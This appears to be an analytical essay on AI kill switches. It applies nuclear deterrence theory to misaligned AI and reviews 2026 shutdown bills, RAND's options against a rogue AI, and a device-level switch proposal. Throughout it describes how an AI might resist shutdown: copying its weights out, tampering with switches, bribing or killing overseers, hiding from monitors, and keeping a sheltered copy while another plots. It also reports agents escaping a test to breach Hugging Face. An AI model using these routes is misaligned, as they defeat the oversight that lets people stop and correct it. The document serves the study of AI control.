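# Kill switches, mutual destruction and the limits of controlling a misaligned AI by threats

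## What a threat must achieve to restrain an AI

A kill switch is any means of stopping an AI system quickly, whether by a software command, a feature of the chips, or a cut to the power or the network. Interest in such switches comes largely from worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users do not want. The obvious use of a switch is to stop a dangerous system, but some writers also hope that the threat of shutdown might deter an AI from turning on people, so that nobody would have to use the switch. The same hope underlies proposals for devices that act automatically when a regular human signal stops, arrangements under which an AI that destroyed humanity would also destroy itself, and warnings to an AI that it may be running inside a simulation whose operators are watching.

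All of these are forms of deterrence, which means preventing an action by making the other party expect to lose by it. Strategists developed much of the theory during the Cold War for governments with nuclear weapons. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) applied it to AI in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*. They propose equipping every computing device in the world with signal-receiving hardware that could erase a superintelligent AI wherever it has spread, and they argue that this ability could deter such an AI from attacking. That depends as much on the AI as on the hardware.

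### Brakes and threats

A kill switch works as a threat only if the AI expects people to use it when the AI misbehaves, and prefers behaving to being shut down. If the switch is used as a brake, it only has to stop the system, whatever the AI believes. An AI doesn't have to be conscious to have beliefs and wants in the sense used here. It "believes" in the switch if it predicts a shutdown and its choices shift accordingly, and it "wants" an outcome if it reliably picks actions that bring the outcome about.

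In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion in war. Brute force seizes or disables something directly, while coercion changes an opponent's choice through fear of harm. Force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but coercion needs a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose. A driver who edges into an intersection, for example, threatens damage to both cars and relies on the other driver seeing him, valuing his own car and having it under control. "The threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle," Schelling wrote. A modern AI is hard to place in this scheme. It responds to its surroundings far more than an empty car does, but nobody can directly determine what, if anything, it would mind losing.

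A kill switch used as a brake must be judged differently from one used as a threat. Schelling drew a similar distinction for jail, which succeeds at confinement when it holds many criminals and at deterrence when few people end up there. Engineers can test a brake by pulling it, but a threat succeeds when it never has to be carried out. That success is hard to confirm, because an AI that the switch deterred leaves the same record as an AI that never meant harm. A hidden brake still stops the system, perhaps more reliably because the AI cannot prepare for it, but a switch cannot deter an AI that does not suspect it exists.

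Glenn Snyder, another strategist of the period, distinguished deterrence, which works on the enemy's intentions, from defense, which reduces the enemy's capability to do damage (quoted in Yamashita, *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*). In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), he tried to join the two in one framework, and his most lasting contribution is a division within deterrence itself. Deterrence by denial makes the other party expect the action to fail, while deterrence by punishment makes it expect to suffer afterwards even if the action succeeds.

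Suppose an AI is considering whether to copy its own weights (the numbers that store a trained model) to an outside server. Tight limits on network traffic deter by denial, because the copying will probably fail. A policy of shutting down any model that tries it deters by punishment. A kill switch works by denial if it fires before the AI gets what it was after, and by punishment if it fires afterwards. Snyder conceded that no absolutely sharp line separates denial from punishment. So a switch built to stop the AI is already a mild threat if the AI knows about it, whether or not anybody intended one.

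### Why an AI would avoid shutdown

The usual argument that an AI would try to avoid shutdown is that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal. The argument doesn't assume a survival instinct. For example, an AI whose only goal is to compute more digits of pi can't compute any after it is shut down, so if it ranks futures by the number of digits, it will rank shutdown below continuing to run. The same reasoning applies to an AI that is trying to cure a disease or raise a company's revenue. Writers on AI safety call this an instrumental reason, because the AI avoids shutdown for the sake of something else.

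The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for such a drive in *The Basic AI Drives*. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy summarise his argument alongside an objection from the machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who holds that AI has not gone through natural selection and so need not have any interest in self-preservation or in dominating people. This seems right about instincts, but it does not apply to the pi-computing AI, which resists shutdown because it calculates that being shut down would hinder its goal. LeCun's objection is stronger as a claim about design, since developers might build systems whose goals end at a set time, or which accept being shut down by their operators. "Almost any goal" describes the range of possible goals, and developers do not choose at random from that range.

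Wittkotter and Yampolskiy reply that an AI could learn the need for survival from humans, that there will be no reliable evidence either way in advance, and that for safety people should assume an AI will try to preserve itself and fiercely resist shutdown. That assumption is cautious for designing a kill switch but optimistic for designing a threat. An AI that does not care whether it runs will not fight the switch, but the switch will not make it behave better either, and if it is misaligned it could do a good deal of harm before anyone stopped it. Anyone planning to rely on a threat should therefore consider what happens if LeCun is right.

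Where the instrumental reason does hold, it gives people leverage, because the AI would lose something if it were shut down. It also gives the AI a motive to get rid of the switch, so that it can have what it wants without that risk. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy collect the methods that earlier writers feared an AI might use: moving its code to a machine where it knows nobody will switch it off, killing the people who have the authority to stop it, or bribing them to sabotage the mechanism. In some formal models of conflict, the threat itself provokes an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

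In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an attack meant to remove the other side's ability to carry out its threat, and a second strike is retaliation that survives a first strike. Only the second strike deters a capable opponent. Albert Wohlstetter made this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine) against "minimum deterrence", a popular doctrine that a few hundred hydrogen bombs were enough because more could only destroy an enemy already destroyed. He objected that this counted weapons before the attack and assumed that all of them would reach their targets afterwards. It would be a similar mistake to test a kill switch on a cooperative AI and quote the result as the odds of stopping a hostile one.

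### Credibility and the seven conditions

A credible threat is one that the other party believes can and will be carried out. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling illustrated the "will" half with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives and keeps a detonator in his pocket. The London police have plenty of means to stop him, but they leave him alone. The chemist explains that he is protected by their belief that he would blow himself up along with them, not by the explosive itself. Even if he is bluffing, the threat works as long as they believe him.

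Even a sincere threat can fail if its target does not take it in and believe it. Schelling describes American and British diplomats who warned the Iranian prime minister Mossadegh in the early 1950s of the damage he might do to his country, but were not sure that he took in what they said. Schelling concluded that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear or understand it, or who cannot control himself.

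The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has turned conditions of this sort into a checklist. *Refining MAIM* (2025) applies the checklist to governments in a critique of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. In the checklist, a "red line" is the act that triggers the response. The conditions also apply when the party being deterred is an AI, though some of the requirements change.

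| Condition for successful deterrence | What it requires when the deterred party is an AI |
|---|---|
| 1. No route to the unwanted action avoids the red line | The AI cannot reach the harmful outcome by steps that each stay within its permissions |
| 2. The deterrer can monitor the red line | People would notice the crossing in time, and the AI expects them to notice |
| 3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly | The AI knows which acts bring shutdown and which do not |
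| 4. The deterrer's capability is credible | The AI believes the switch would stop it, including any copies, after its best attempt to disable the switch |
| 5. The deterrer's will is credible | The AI believes the people in charge would accept the cost of losing its services |
| 6. The threat outweighs the potential net gains | Shutdown, as the AI ranks outcomes, is bad enough to offset what it could gain |
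| 7. The deterred party responds to costs and benefits | The AI weighs consequences before it acts, and the weighing governs what it does |

Condition 1 is hard to meet when an AI gains power gradually. MIRI worries about "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small for any one of them to justify a response. A developer would face the same problem with an AI that acquires slightly broader access each month, always with a plausible work reason. On condition 2, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy suggest unannounced checks on random samples of an AI's activity. The AI would never know when it was being watched, so a modest amount of inspection could disproportionately raise its expectation of being caught.

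The easily forgotten half of condition 3 is the assurance that the victim can avoid the harm by complying. For Schelling, every threat includes this assurance, even if it is unspoken. He wrote of a victim who lacks it, "The prospect of certain death may stun him, but it gives him no choice." A conditional threat, which people carry out only if the AI commits the forbidden act, gives the AI a reason to behave. A standing risk of shutdown does not, because it applies whatever the AI does.

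On condition 5, a shutdown seems far less destructive than a nuclear exchange, so it should be easier to believe that someone would order one. That stops being true once hospitals, banks and power grids depend on the system. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy foresee officials who are afraid to apply the law to an AI because they might lose the services it provides. They would require every such service to have a basic version that runs with the AI switched off. This would make the threat more credible as well as making the grid more resilient.

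Mossadegh is a fair guide to condition 7. An AI may never receive the relevant information, or may receive it and infer nothing from it. Training may also have left it with habits that it follows whatever it infers. MIRI asks only that the deterred party consider costs and benefits at all, which is far less than perfect rationality. But even that is not a safe assumption about a system that plans carefully on one task and not at all on the next.

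### How sure the AI must be

A short calculation joins most of these conditions together. Let *W* be what the AI gets, on its own scale of better and worse, if it defies people and escapes punishment. Let *P* be what it gets if it defies them and they punish it, and *C* what it gets if it complies. Let *b* be its belief, between 0 and 1, that punishment will follow defiance. Defiance then brings *P* with probability *b* and *W* with probability 1 − *b*, so the AI complies if

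*C* > *bP* + (1 − *b*)*W*

and, as long as *W* is larger than *P*, this rearranges to

*b* > (*W* − *C*) / (*W* − *P*).

The numerator is what the AI gives up by complying. The denominator is how much worse it is for the AI to be punished for defiance than to get away with it. Yamashita reproduces a similar formula from the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to succeed when the aggressor sees that the probability of retaliation, times its costs and risks, exceeds the probability of no retaliation times the benefit. If we measure the costs and the benefit relative to not attacking, George's formula is the same as the inequality above.

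The condition is demanding, as some purely illustrative numbers show. If *W* is 100, *C* is 20 and *P* is 0, the AI complies only if *b* exceeds 80/100, or 0.8. For punishment to follow, people must detect the defiance, the switch must work, and they must be willing to use it. If each step has a probability of 0.9, given that the earlier steps succeeded, the product is about 0.73. The threat then fails, because defiance is worth about 27 to this AI and compliance is worth 20.

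If three links at 90 percent reflect the true odds, the system catches and stops the defiant AI 73 times in 100, which most people would consider respectable. But the threat of being stopped does not deter this particular AI, which defies people every time. Each improvement to a link makes the system somewhat better at stopping the AI, but on this simple model the threat has no effect until the AI's belief in it reaches the threshold. That would require each of the three links to reach roughly 93 percent.

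If the switch stays the same but *C* rises to 60, so that the AI can get more of what it wants by cooperating, the threshold falls to 0.4. The same three links easily exceed it.

The calculation treats *b* as fixed, but a capable AI may be able to change it. If the AI can tamper with the switch beforehand and cut its probability of working from 0.9 to 0.4, *b* falls to about 0.32 and the threat fails even when *C* is 60. The middle link should therefore be the reliability of the switch after a first strike. The AI may also overestimate or underestimate that reliability. If it underestimates a good switch, it will defy people anyway, and they will have to use the switch.

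The inequality also explains a weakness of denial. Many strategists regard credible denial as more stable than punishment and less prone to escalation, but MIRI notes that it may not deter unless it all but guarantees failure. Suppose an AI tries to copy itself out, a firewall blocks the attempt, and nothing else happens. The AI is as well off as if it had complied, so *P* equals *C*, the fraction equals 1, and the AI may as well keep trying unless failure is certain. The firewall can still block such an AI's attempts, but it begins to deter them only when a blocked attempt leaves the AI worse off than complying would.

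Timing can make a punishment ineffective in much the same way, because shutdown may take very little from an AI that can finish what it set out to do before the switch fires. With *P* at 90 and the other figures as in the first example, the fraction comes to 8. The AI's belief that the threat will be carried out cannot exceed 1, so the threat cannot restrain it. A human parallel is the attacker who does not expect to survive. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager, 2024) sets out the critics' case against deterring terrorists, which rests partly on the political scientist Robert Pape's observation that many of them are "willing to die". Such a person may still care a great deal about the cause, so a threat to the cause might deter him even if a threat to his life does not. Similarly, to deter an AI that cares about its goal but not its own operation, the operators would have to make shutdown include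 undoing whatever the AI had achieved, which is often impossible.

### An AI with little to lose

Discussions of kill switches give *C*, the value to the AI of complying, less attention than any other quantity in the inequality, but developers routinely lower it by replacing one model with the next. Suppose an AI would get 60 by complying if it stayed in operation, and 0 if a successor with different goals replaced it. If it puts the chance of replacement at two in three, compliance is worth 20 to it, and the bar is back at 0.8. If it is nearly sure of replacement and *C* falls to 5, the bar is 0.95. A threat that depends on three links would fall short of that even if two of them were certain to work and the third had a probability of 0.9.

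This is Schelling's missing assurance expressed in numbers. The threat of shutdown has its full effect on an AI that expects to keep running if it behaves, but an AI due to be retired next month doesn't expect that. A worse punishment would help a little, if the operators knew of anything the AI ranked below shutdown. They have more room to raise *C*, by offering a successor that shares some of the AI's goals or promising to preserve its weights, provided the AI cares about such things. Either offer works only if the AI believes it, so the developers' promises have to be as credible as their threats.

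## Emergency shutdown laws and plans of 2026

Sponsors of the kill switches that American legislators took up in 2026 want somebody to be able to stop a dangerous model quickly. The political trigger was a breach in July, when autonomous agents built on OpenAI models escaped a testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, usually with access to software tools.) *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (The Korea Times, 2026) links this breach and others like it to fears that developers have lost control of the latest AI programs. Two bills in Congress and a set of proposals from California's government followed. None had become law when California published its proposals in November.

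### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. They did so days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico report reposted by Lieu's office. The drafting stamp on the U.S. House text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had probably settled most of the wording before the incident became public.

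The bill applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would revise these definitions every year. Some revision will be necessary because the cost of developing a model of a given size drops below a fixed dollar threshold as computing gets cheaper. The revenue test is a stranger choice because it leaves out a laboratory that has trained a very capable model but hasn't yet sold much, although such a model could be as dangerous as any on the market.

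Each company would have to maintain the technical means to stop inference (running a trained model to produce outputs), end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company first slows the model or disables one of its capabilities, and moves dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The agency would have 90 days from enactment to require the switch but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutdown, so companies might have to install one before the standards were available. The text does not require shutdown rehearsals, though the agency could perhaps add that requirement by rule.

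The Secretary holds the emergency power and must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials check the confirmation by audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

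Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

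The second trigger comes late, after people have died or the money has been lost. The fourth comes very early. Read literally, it covers a coding agent that loosens one of its own restrictions without permission to finish a job, which is a fairly ordinary failure. Much therefore depends on the Secretary's judgement of what is proportionate.

All four triggers exclude events that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's flaws under controlled conditions. The exclusion makes sense for experiments in which researchers try to provoke bad behaviour, but it may also cover the Hugging Face breach, which began inside an evaluation. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, and the company could argue that the whole episode was part of the test. It would be odd if the bill did not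 cover the breach that prompted it, and a sentence on escapes from testing would settle the question.

Under this bill, the government would order the company to use its own switch, rather than hold one itself, and fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying (the maximum for other violations is $2 million a day). For a company that only just meets the revenue test and takes in about $1.4 million a day, the higher fine would be about 14 times its revenue. But the fine alone would not make the largest developers obey. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in about $82 million a day, so on revenue alone it would lose less by paying than by closing its whole service. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene, and few companies would want to defy a shutdown order in public.

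Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress needed to get the bill "across the finish line this year". His office posted the interview under the title *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill-tracking site PolicyRisk lists the *AI Kill Switch Act* as H.R. 9917, in committee.

### The Senate's emergency button

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. According to Kennedy's summary, reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026), the bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The developer would decide when to use it. The House bill goes further because it lets the government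 order a shutdown that the developer does not want.

Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy refused because he said another study would mean more delay. The objection blocked quick passage but did not kill the bill. Semafor reported in September that the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was a separate bipartisan one that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were working on with Majority Leader John Thune. Cruz said that bill dealt with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", and a bill on those risks need not include a shutdown duty.

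### California's order and the November proposals

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News's *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes in the law, including a way to require a kill switch. Their recommendations could become the basis of a special legislative session, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

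The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. It recommends that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would act only as a backstop, when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to the CalMatters article *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

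California's standard for an order differs from the one in the House bill. Officials could act before any incident, on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News), which reports these details, adds that the recommendations are not binding until the legislature approves them. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, would take over the matter.

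The proposals are most useful on what a developer's emergency plan should contain. California law already requires large developers to publish frameworks on how they manage safety incidents and assess catastrophic risk, but publishing a framework does not ensure that a developer can shut its systems down. An existing industry commitment does not ensure this either. The German broadcaster DW pointed out in July that it was voluntary and did not mandate a kill switch. The Californian scheme would require developers to prepare with their cloud providers to halt training runs, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent technical bodies would periodically test the procedures and check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan describes these requirements in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي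 من الشركات* (roughly, "California moves to take the AI off switch from the companies").

Training runs are an important addition. The House bill names inference and user access but not training, so whether it covers training depends on how "shut down" is interpreted. Testing matters at least as much, because an untested switch may fail for mundane reasons, such as an expired password or an undocumented dependency. The tests will be of little use if the testers are reluctant to fail a client. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. The agencies suggest that state officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

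### What each switch would turn off

"Shutting down an AI" can mean anything from ending one task to disconnecting a continent. The table lists the main possibilities in order of size.

| What people switch off | Who can do it | What else stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its user, or the company that operates it | The task, perhaps half finished | Other agents on the same model, and programs the agent has started elsewhere |
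| One developer's service | The developer, or the cloud company that hosts it | Every product that customers have built on the model | Other developers' models, and copies outside the developer's control |
| A data centre | Its owner, or a government with the legal power to order it | Unrelated services in the same building, such as payments or medical records | The same model in other data centres |
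| Copies on other people's machines | Each machine's owner, once somebody has found the copy | Whatever else those machines do | Copies that nobody has found |
| The internet | Network operators and governments acting together; no single body controls it | Most communication and commerce, including the responders' own | Copies on machines that still have power |

The House bill and the Californian proposals both deal mainly with the first two rows. At that scale, one company can act within minutes and knows what it is switching off. An agent that has broken into someone else's network usually still runs on the developer's servers and only sends commands out, so cutting off inference stops it wherever those commands have reached. This no longer works once the agent or a thief has copied the weights to other hardware, or the developer has published them.

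In May the British Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, according to Computer Weekly. The campaign group Control AI supports the idea, arguing that Britain cannot be sovereign over AI if it cannot shut down a model that threatens national security. Such a power would still work if the developer refused to cooperate or had lost control of its own systems. However, turning off a large data centre could cut off thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the model, and a model that runs in several countries would survive the loss of its British servers.

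There is not much of a plan for the fourth row. The Californian officials concede that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan. No American agency has a list of such servers, and many are abroad. None of the bills would build the stop into the chips, for example through licences that expire unless renewed.

### RAND's options for an AI that has spread

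In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research institute, considered an extreme case in which an AI has escaped control and spread to machines around the world, so no developer or data-centre owner can stop it alone. He examined three responses: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, a global internet shutdown, and other AI systems built to fight the rogue one.

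A nuclear weapon detonated at high altitude produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area without destroying buildings. Using one doesn't require cooperation from the owners of the computers running the AI. But nobody knows how much of the equipment below would fail, and an AI with copies on several continents would survive a pulse over one of them. The pulse would also disable hospitals, water pumps and emergency services, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonation for the start of a war.

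A complete shutdown of the internet would isolate the copies of the AI, but each would keep running on its own machine and could reconnect when service returned. People would have to find and erase the copies before then, without the network they normally use to coordinate such work. The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks designed to route around failures, so a global shutdown would require governments and operators to act together quickly. Some would refuse or be slow, and the AI might use whatever links remained.

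The third option is to release specialised programs against the rogue AI. Some would spread through networks and compete with it for computing power, while others would find and destroy its copies. In principle, this does the least collateral damage. But people would have to build, in advance, software that spreads by itself and can outperform a capable opponent. They would also have to keep control of it, and if they could do all this reliably, they might not have lost control of the first AI.

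Vermeer concluded that existing technical means might not work against an AI that had spread this widely. This assessment rests on engineering judgement, since other options are conceivable and nobody has tried any of his three at full scale. It still seems hard to overturn, because each step up the scale would cause more collateral damage and leave less confidence that the AI had stopped. An official would also have to weigh the certain catastrophe of a failed grid or a dead internet against an uncertain one caused by the AI. Most would probably hesitate, and the AI could keep spreading in the meantime.

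### The arguments over a mandate

Supporters of the bills mostly have smaller emergencies in mind. Lawmakers cite the July incident as evidence that safety planning cannot rely on developers' voluntary commitments alone, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Their case is good for a model that misbehaves on its developer's own servers, where a tested shutoff is worth having even if it couldn't stop a superintelligence. It replaces a long, improvised response with a short, routine one, and it works equally well whether the cause is a misaligned goal, a software fault or a criminal using a stolen account.

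Paul objected on the Senate floor that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. The thresholds in the House bill answer most of this objection, because a maker of prescription software with modest revenue would not have to build a kill switch. However, if that software runs on a large developer's model, it stops when the model stops. The economic harm comes from this dependence and will grow as more services rely on a handful of models. The bill's provision for moving operations to a backup or an earlier version is the right kind of remedy and resembles the basic fallback services that Wittkotter and Yampolskiy proposed. It helps only if somebody has kept the fallback working and the earlier version does not have the same fault.

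Critics are also right that there is no single place to shut an AI off, which is a strong reason not to count on a kill switch against one that has already copied itself widely. But it is little reason to go without a switch, since an AI's developer is usually the first party able to stop it and may have only a short time to do so easily.

Attackers could also target a shutdown mechanism. Whoever gained control of it could cut off a developer's customers, or threaten to. The House bill limits this danger by leaving each company with its own switch, so an intruder would have to break into several companies to stop several models. A universal system like the one Wittkotter and Yampolskiy describe would lack this protection. Companies can reduce the remaining risk by requiring two people to authorise a full shutdown and by keeping the controls off the ordinary network. The preserved weights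 would let them restore the service after a false alarm, but would not undo the effects of the outage on users such as hospitals.

Late detection seems to me the most serious of these problems, and the July incident illustrates it.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. Even a perfect kill switch used that day would have come a week too late. The legal deadlines for reporting an incident also start only when the company notices it. The House bill would give companies 15 days. California's proposals are much better, and would cut the state's own 15-day limit to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks.

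### Whether the measures would influence an AI

The fines and emergency orders in these measures apply to companies, and none of the measures is meant to change what an AI chooses to do. The closest they come to threatening the AI is the House bill's list of covered incidents, which includes sabotaging a shutdown and hiding from monitors. A model that learned of the law could treat the list as a set of red lines.

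The penalty under these laws and plans would be rather mild for a misaligned AI. The Secretary may respond with no more than a slowdown, and the company must preserve the weights in any case. In California, officials would have to lift the order once the danger had passed. An AI that cares only about its long-term goal might lose just a few weeks, unless the developer used the pause to retrain it. If it lost only that time, *P* would be close to *C* in the earlier inequality, and only near certainty of being caught would deter the AI.

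The same leniency makes the measures more useful for stopping an AI. Officials will order a shutdown sooner, and on weaker evidence, if they can reverse it than if they must permanently destroy a valuable system. Investigators also need the weights to find out what went wrong. If legislators wanted the threat of shutdown to deter an AI as well, they would have to make shutdown more permanent, and people would then be slower to use it.

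## A shutdown capability used as a threat, announced or hidden

The emergency switch that legislators want only has to stop the system, but Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want theirs to make a superintelligent AI obey human law as well. Their switch therefore has to work against an AI that knows about it, and much of what the AI learns about the switch will also help the AI attack it.

### A switch on every device

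Wittkotter and Yampolskiy suppose that the AI can rewrite any software, steal any encryption key that an ordinary processor has handled, and hide on anything that stores data. They put no trust in safety features inside the AI's own code, because the AI could edit them. But they assume that it obeys the laws of physics, and most of their plan depends on one such limit, which is that software on a computer's main processor cannot alter a separate chip that treats everything it receives from that processor as data and never as instructions.

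The plan has four main parts:

- a receiver in each device for a kill signal, which people could send by radio or over the internet, and which a local component could also trigger automatically
- "key-safes", which are chips that hold encryption keys and never reveal them to the main processor, so that the AI cannot forge or alter messages
- "watchdogs", which are separate chips between the processor and the disk or network that check programs and traffic and report violations to outside recorders without alerting the AI
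- "shelters", which are protected storage sites, probably run by governments, where cooperative AIs would survive a general shutdown

Cutting the power only pauses an AI that can restart from files on a disk, so the kill signal would put each device into a safe mode that locks out the AI and any software it wrote. People could then erase the AI's code and data from the device's memory while its owner kept working. Devices too old to have a receiver for the signal would need to be retrofitted or destroyed.

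The shelters provide the assurance every threat needs, that those who comply will be spared, because an AI that behaves can expect to survive even if people have to kill the others. They also give an AI in hiding a reason to come forward. However, a misaligned AI could register one copy of itself in a shelter and use another copy outside to plot. If the plot failed, the registered copy would survive unless investigators connected the two.

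Under one part of the scheme, the punishment is public but the evidence is secret. After the random checks described earlier, officials would offer an AI a pardon for every violation it confessed. If it left out even one for which they had evidence, they would terminate it. Suppose an AI has committed ten violations and thinks officials have a 10 percent chance of holding evidence of each, independently of the others. The chance that they have no evidence of any is only about 35 percent, so silence is risky. A full confession would seem safe only if the AI believed that officials would honor the pardon.

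The obvious objection is that nobody could build all this. *An open response to Wittkotter and Yampolskiy*, a forum reply to the pair's companion paper, argues that a civilisation able to coordinate such a system would also be able to avoid releasing a misaligned AI. It adds that the AI would stay hidden until discovery no longer posed much of a threat to it, so people would not know when to send the signal. Data can also survive where no signal reaches, such as on a disconnected drive, printed paper, or an abandoned solar-powered device.

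The point about coordination is hard to answer. Surviving copies are a bigger problem for erasing the AI than for deterring it, because a program on paper does nothing until somebody runs it again, and an AI might work hard to avoid losing nearly all its computers. But a very patient AI might accept that loss if it expected someone to revive it eventually. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists unanswered questions about a global off switch, including how far AI could spread before a switch became infeasible, and notes that current plans have no concrete goal.

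Wittkotter and Yampolskiy expect the AI to respond, perhaps by disabling the switch, acquiring the ability to destroy humanity to make its own threat, or building a technological base that people could not reach. They also concede that deterrence alone is not enough, because no software had yet come to understand deterrence on its own. An AI that does not understand the consequences might attack anyway, and the switch would then have to stop it.

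### What the AI knows about the switch

A kill switch can deter an AI only if the AI suspects it exists, but knowing the details may help the AI escape. The table compares four ways operators might handle this.

| Case | What the AI must believe to be deterred | Evidence the AI could gather | If it defies people anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and real | The switch will still work after the AI's best attempt to disable it | Designs, test records, shutdowns of other systems, and its own search for weaknesses | The switch may fail, because the AI knew what to attack |
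| Hidden and real | Some switch probably exists, although nobody has told it so | Published proposals, shutdown laws, unexplained hardware | The switch probably works |
| Announced, with details withheld | The operators are telling the truth, and it cannot find the mechanism in time | Their record of honesty, outside audits, partial demonstrations | The switch probably works, unless the AI has found it |
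| Pure bluff | The same as for a real switch with details withheld | The same, plus missing traces such as purchases, staff and tests | Nothing stops it |

A known switch is the best choice if knowing about it doesn't help the AI defeat it. An AI might know exactly where the circuit breaker is and still be unable to reach it or influence the guard beside it. Cryptographers similarly design systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy partly follow this approach. They would publish the designs of the watchdog chips so that many experts could look for flaws, but keep the keys secret and never reveal which detection tools were running.

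Complete secrecy is hard to achieve because AI models learn from public text, which includes proposals for hidden switches and news reports about bills that would require switches. An AI that knows this will assign some probability to a switch that nobody has mentioned. That suspicion may be far too weak to restrain the AI, though, and operators who want to strengthen the suspicion have to say something about a switch.

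Suppose an AI will comply only if it puts the chance of a successful shutdown above 50 percent. The inequality in the first section produces thresholds of this kind.

- If operators describe the switch fully, the AI finds ways to reduce the switch's reliability to 40 percent. It defies them, and they stop it 40 times in 100.
- If they hide the switch, the AI puts the chance of a shutdown at 10 percent and defies them. The switch works 90 times in 100.
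- If they announce the switch but withhold the details, the AI gives the claim a 70 percent chance of being true and a true switch an 80 percent chance of working. The product is 56 percent, so it complies.

Withholding the details works best here because it prevents the attempt altogether. But if the AI has more to gain, and its threshold is 70 percent, it will defy people in all three cases. The hidden switch is then the most effective, stopping the AI 90 times in 100, compared with 80 for the switch announced in outline. Operators would have to choose without knowing the threshold. Announcing the switch in outline helps only if the AI is close enough to indifference for a vague threat to sway it. Otherwise, the announcement makes the switch somewhat less reliable.

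### Several routes to shutdown

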